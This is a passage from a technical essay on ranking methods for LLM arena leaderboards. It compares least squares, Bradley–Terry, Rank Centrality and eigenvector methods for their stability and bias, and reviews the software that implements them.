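The four-model example gives no general reason to expect rankings based on eigenvectors, often called spectral rankings, to be more stable. In each method below, the quickest way to put A first by removing votes is to delete some of B's 30 wins over A.

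| Method | B's lead over A in Elo points | Removals needed |
|---|---|---|
| Precision-weighted least squares | 1 | 1 |
| Unweighted least squares | 15 | 4 |
| Rank Centrality | 11 | 4 |
| Bradley–Terry | 12 | 6 |
| Eigenvector of Harker's matrix | 33 | 8 |

The eigenvector method needs the most removals because it widens the gap between B and A, but that gap is not evidence that B is better. Multiplying Rank Centrality's moves by the number of votes raises the number of removals it needs from 4 to 5.

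Evidence from other fields is mostly about PageRank. *Mathematically ranking ranking methods* (2011) describes a study by Timothy Chartier and colleagues of a perfect sports season, in which every team beats all the weaker ones. A single upset could rearrange PageRank's entire list, and PageRank was most sensitive near the bottom. The same upset changed only the ranks of the two teams involved under Massey's method, which applies least squares to score margins, and Colley's method. Both of these methods solve linear systems.

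A perfect season is an extreme case, and arena votes usually contain wins in both directions. But *Ranking stability and super-stable nodes in complex networks* also found PageRank unreliable on random networks with missing or noisy links. In networks with very well-connected hubs, a few nodes kept their ranks. Ng et al., in *Link Analysis, Eigenvectors and Stability*, derived conditions under which PageRank and HITS are stable and gave examples of instability when those conditions fail.

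Some spectral methods tolerate errors. *Spectral Ranking using Seriation* (2014) proves that its method recovers the exact order if the errors are random and not too numerous, but this guarantee does not cover a few carefully chosen votes. *Byzantine Spectral Ranking* (2022) builds on Rank Centrality to deal with faulty or malicious voters, which is closer to what an arena would need.

### Errors that every method shares

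If four methods agree, the ranking does not depend much on which one the analyst uses. All four used the same votes, so comparing them cannot reveal a bias in those votes. If voters favour long answers, or a company published the luckiest of many private versions, as Singh and colleagues describe, every method will rank the same models too high.

Resampling has the same limitation. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* fitted Bradley–Terry to the verdicts of eight language models. The resulting rankings correlated with the human ranking at 0.87 to 0.98, but the ratings were off by 28 to 63 Elo points on average, mostly because the verdicts exaggerated the gaps between strong and weak models. Each resample repeated this error, so the standard errors did not include it. Only outside evidence, such as votes from different people or fresh votes on a model chosen earlier, can expose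 this kind of bias.

### Software

Logarithmic least squares and Harker's matrix need no special software. LMArena's Arena-Rank package is the natural baseline for Bradley–Terry. The package has an option to give extra weight to models with few battles, so the analyst should note whether it is on.

Evalica is an open-source toolkit that offers Elo, Bradley–Terry, Newman's variant, average win rates, PageRank and an eigenvector method. In *Reliable, Reproducible, and Really Fast Leaderboards with Evalica*, Ustalov (2024) tested it on 1.7 million arena comparisons. Its Bradley–Terry fit took 1.2 seconds, compared with 52 seconds for the arena's earlier code, and this speed makes thousands of resamples practical. Evalica's eigenvector method uses counts of wins and ties, so it differs from Saaty's method, and it doesn't use reciprocal win ratios or Harker's correction for missing pairs.

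Scorio, the library behind *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling*, covers more methods, including Rank Centrality and HodgeRank. But its input must be a table showing whether each model answered each question correctly, with no missing entries. Only two models answer each arena prompt, so the analyst would have to adapt the code to accept win counts.

### Arguments for and against replacement

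A matrix ranking does not depend on the order of the votes, which is a good reason to prefer it to online Elo. Online Elo ratings do not converge to the true strengths even when such strengths exist (Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil, 2024, *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models*). The batch Bradley–Terry fit also ignores vote order, so a leaderboard that uses it would not gain this advantage by switching to a matrix ranking.

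Matrix methods also make indirect comparisons easy to inspect. An operator could publish the chains of results behind the estimate for A against D, along with the cyclic share from HodgeRank. Both are useful, but the operator can compute them from the same votes and show them beside a Bradley–Terry rating.

A stronger argument is that when the votes contain a cycle, the organisers' choice of matches can decide which model leads under Bradley–Terry, even if every pair's win rate stays the same. Suppose C and A had met 900 times instead of 90, with the same two-to-one result. Unweighted least squares would still rank the models B, A, C, D, because no ratio has changed. Bradley–Terry would move C from third place to first, about 22 Elo points ahead of B.

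This protection gives rarely compared pairs too much influence. Precision weights reduce that influence but make the ranking depend again on how often each pair meets. An operator could also keep Bradley–Terry and limit the influence of frequently compared pairs by giving their votes less weight.

Bradley–Terry also has practical advantages. It usually needs no substitute values for one-sided records, can include terms for biases such as answer position, and comes with standard confidence intervals and tests. Switching to precision-weighted least squares would change little where votes are plentiful and consistent. The methods can differ more when votes conflict, but there is no evidence yet that the matrix ranking would be better in those cases.
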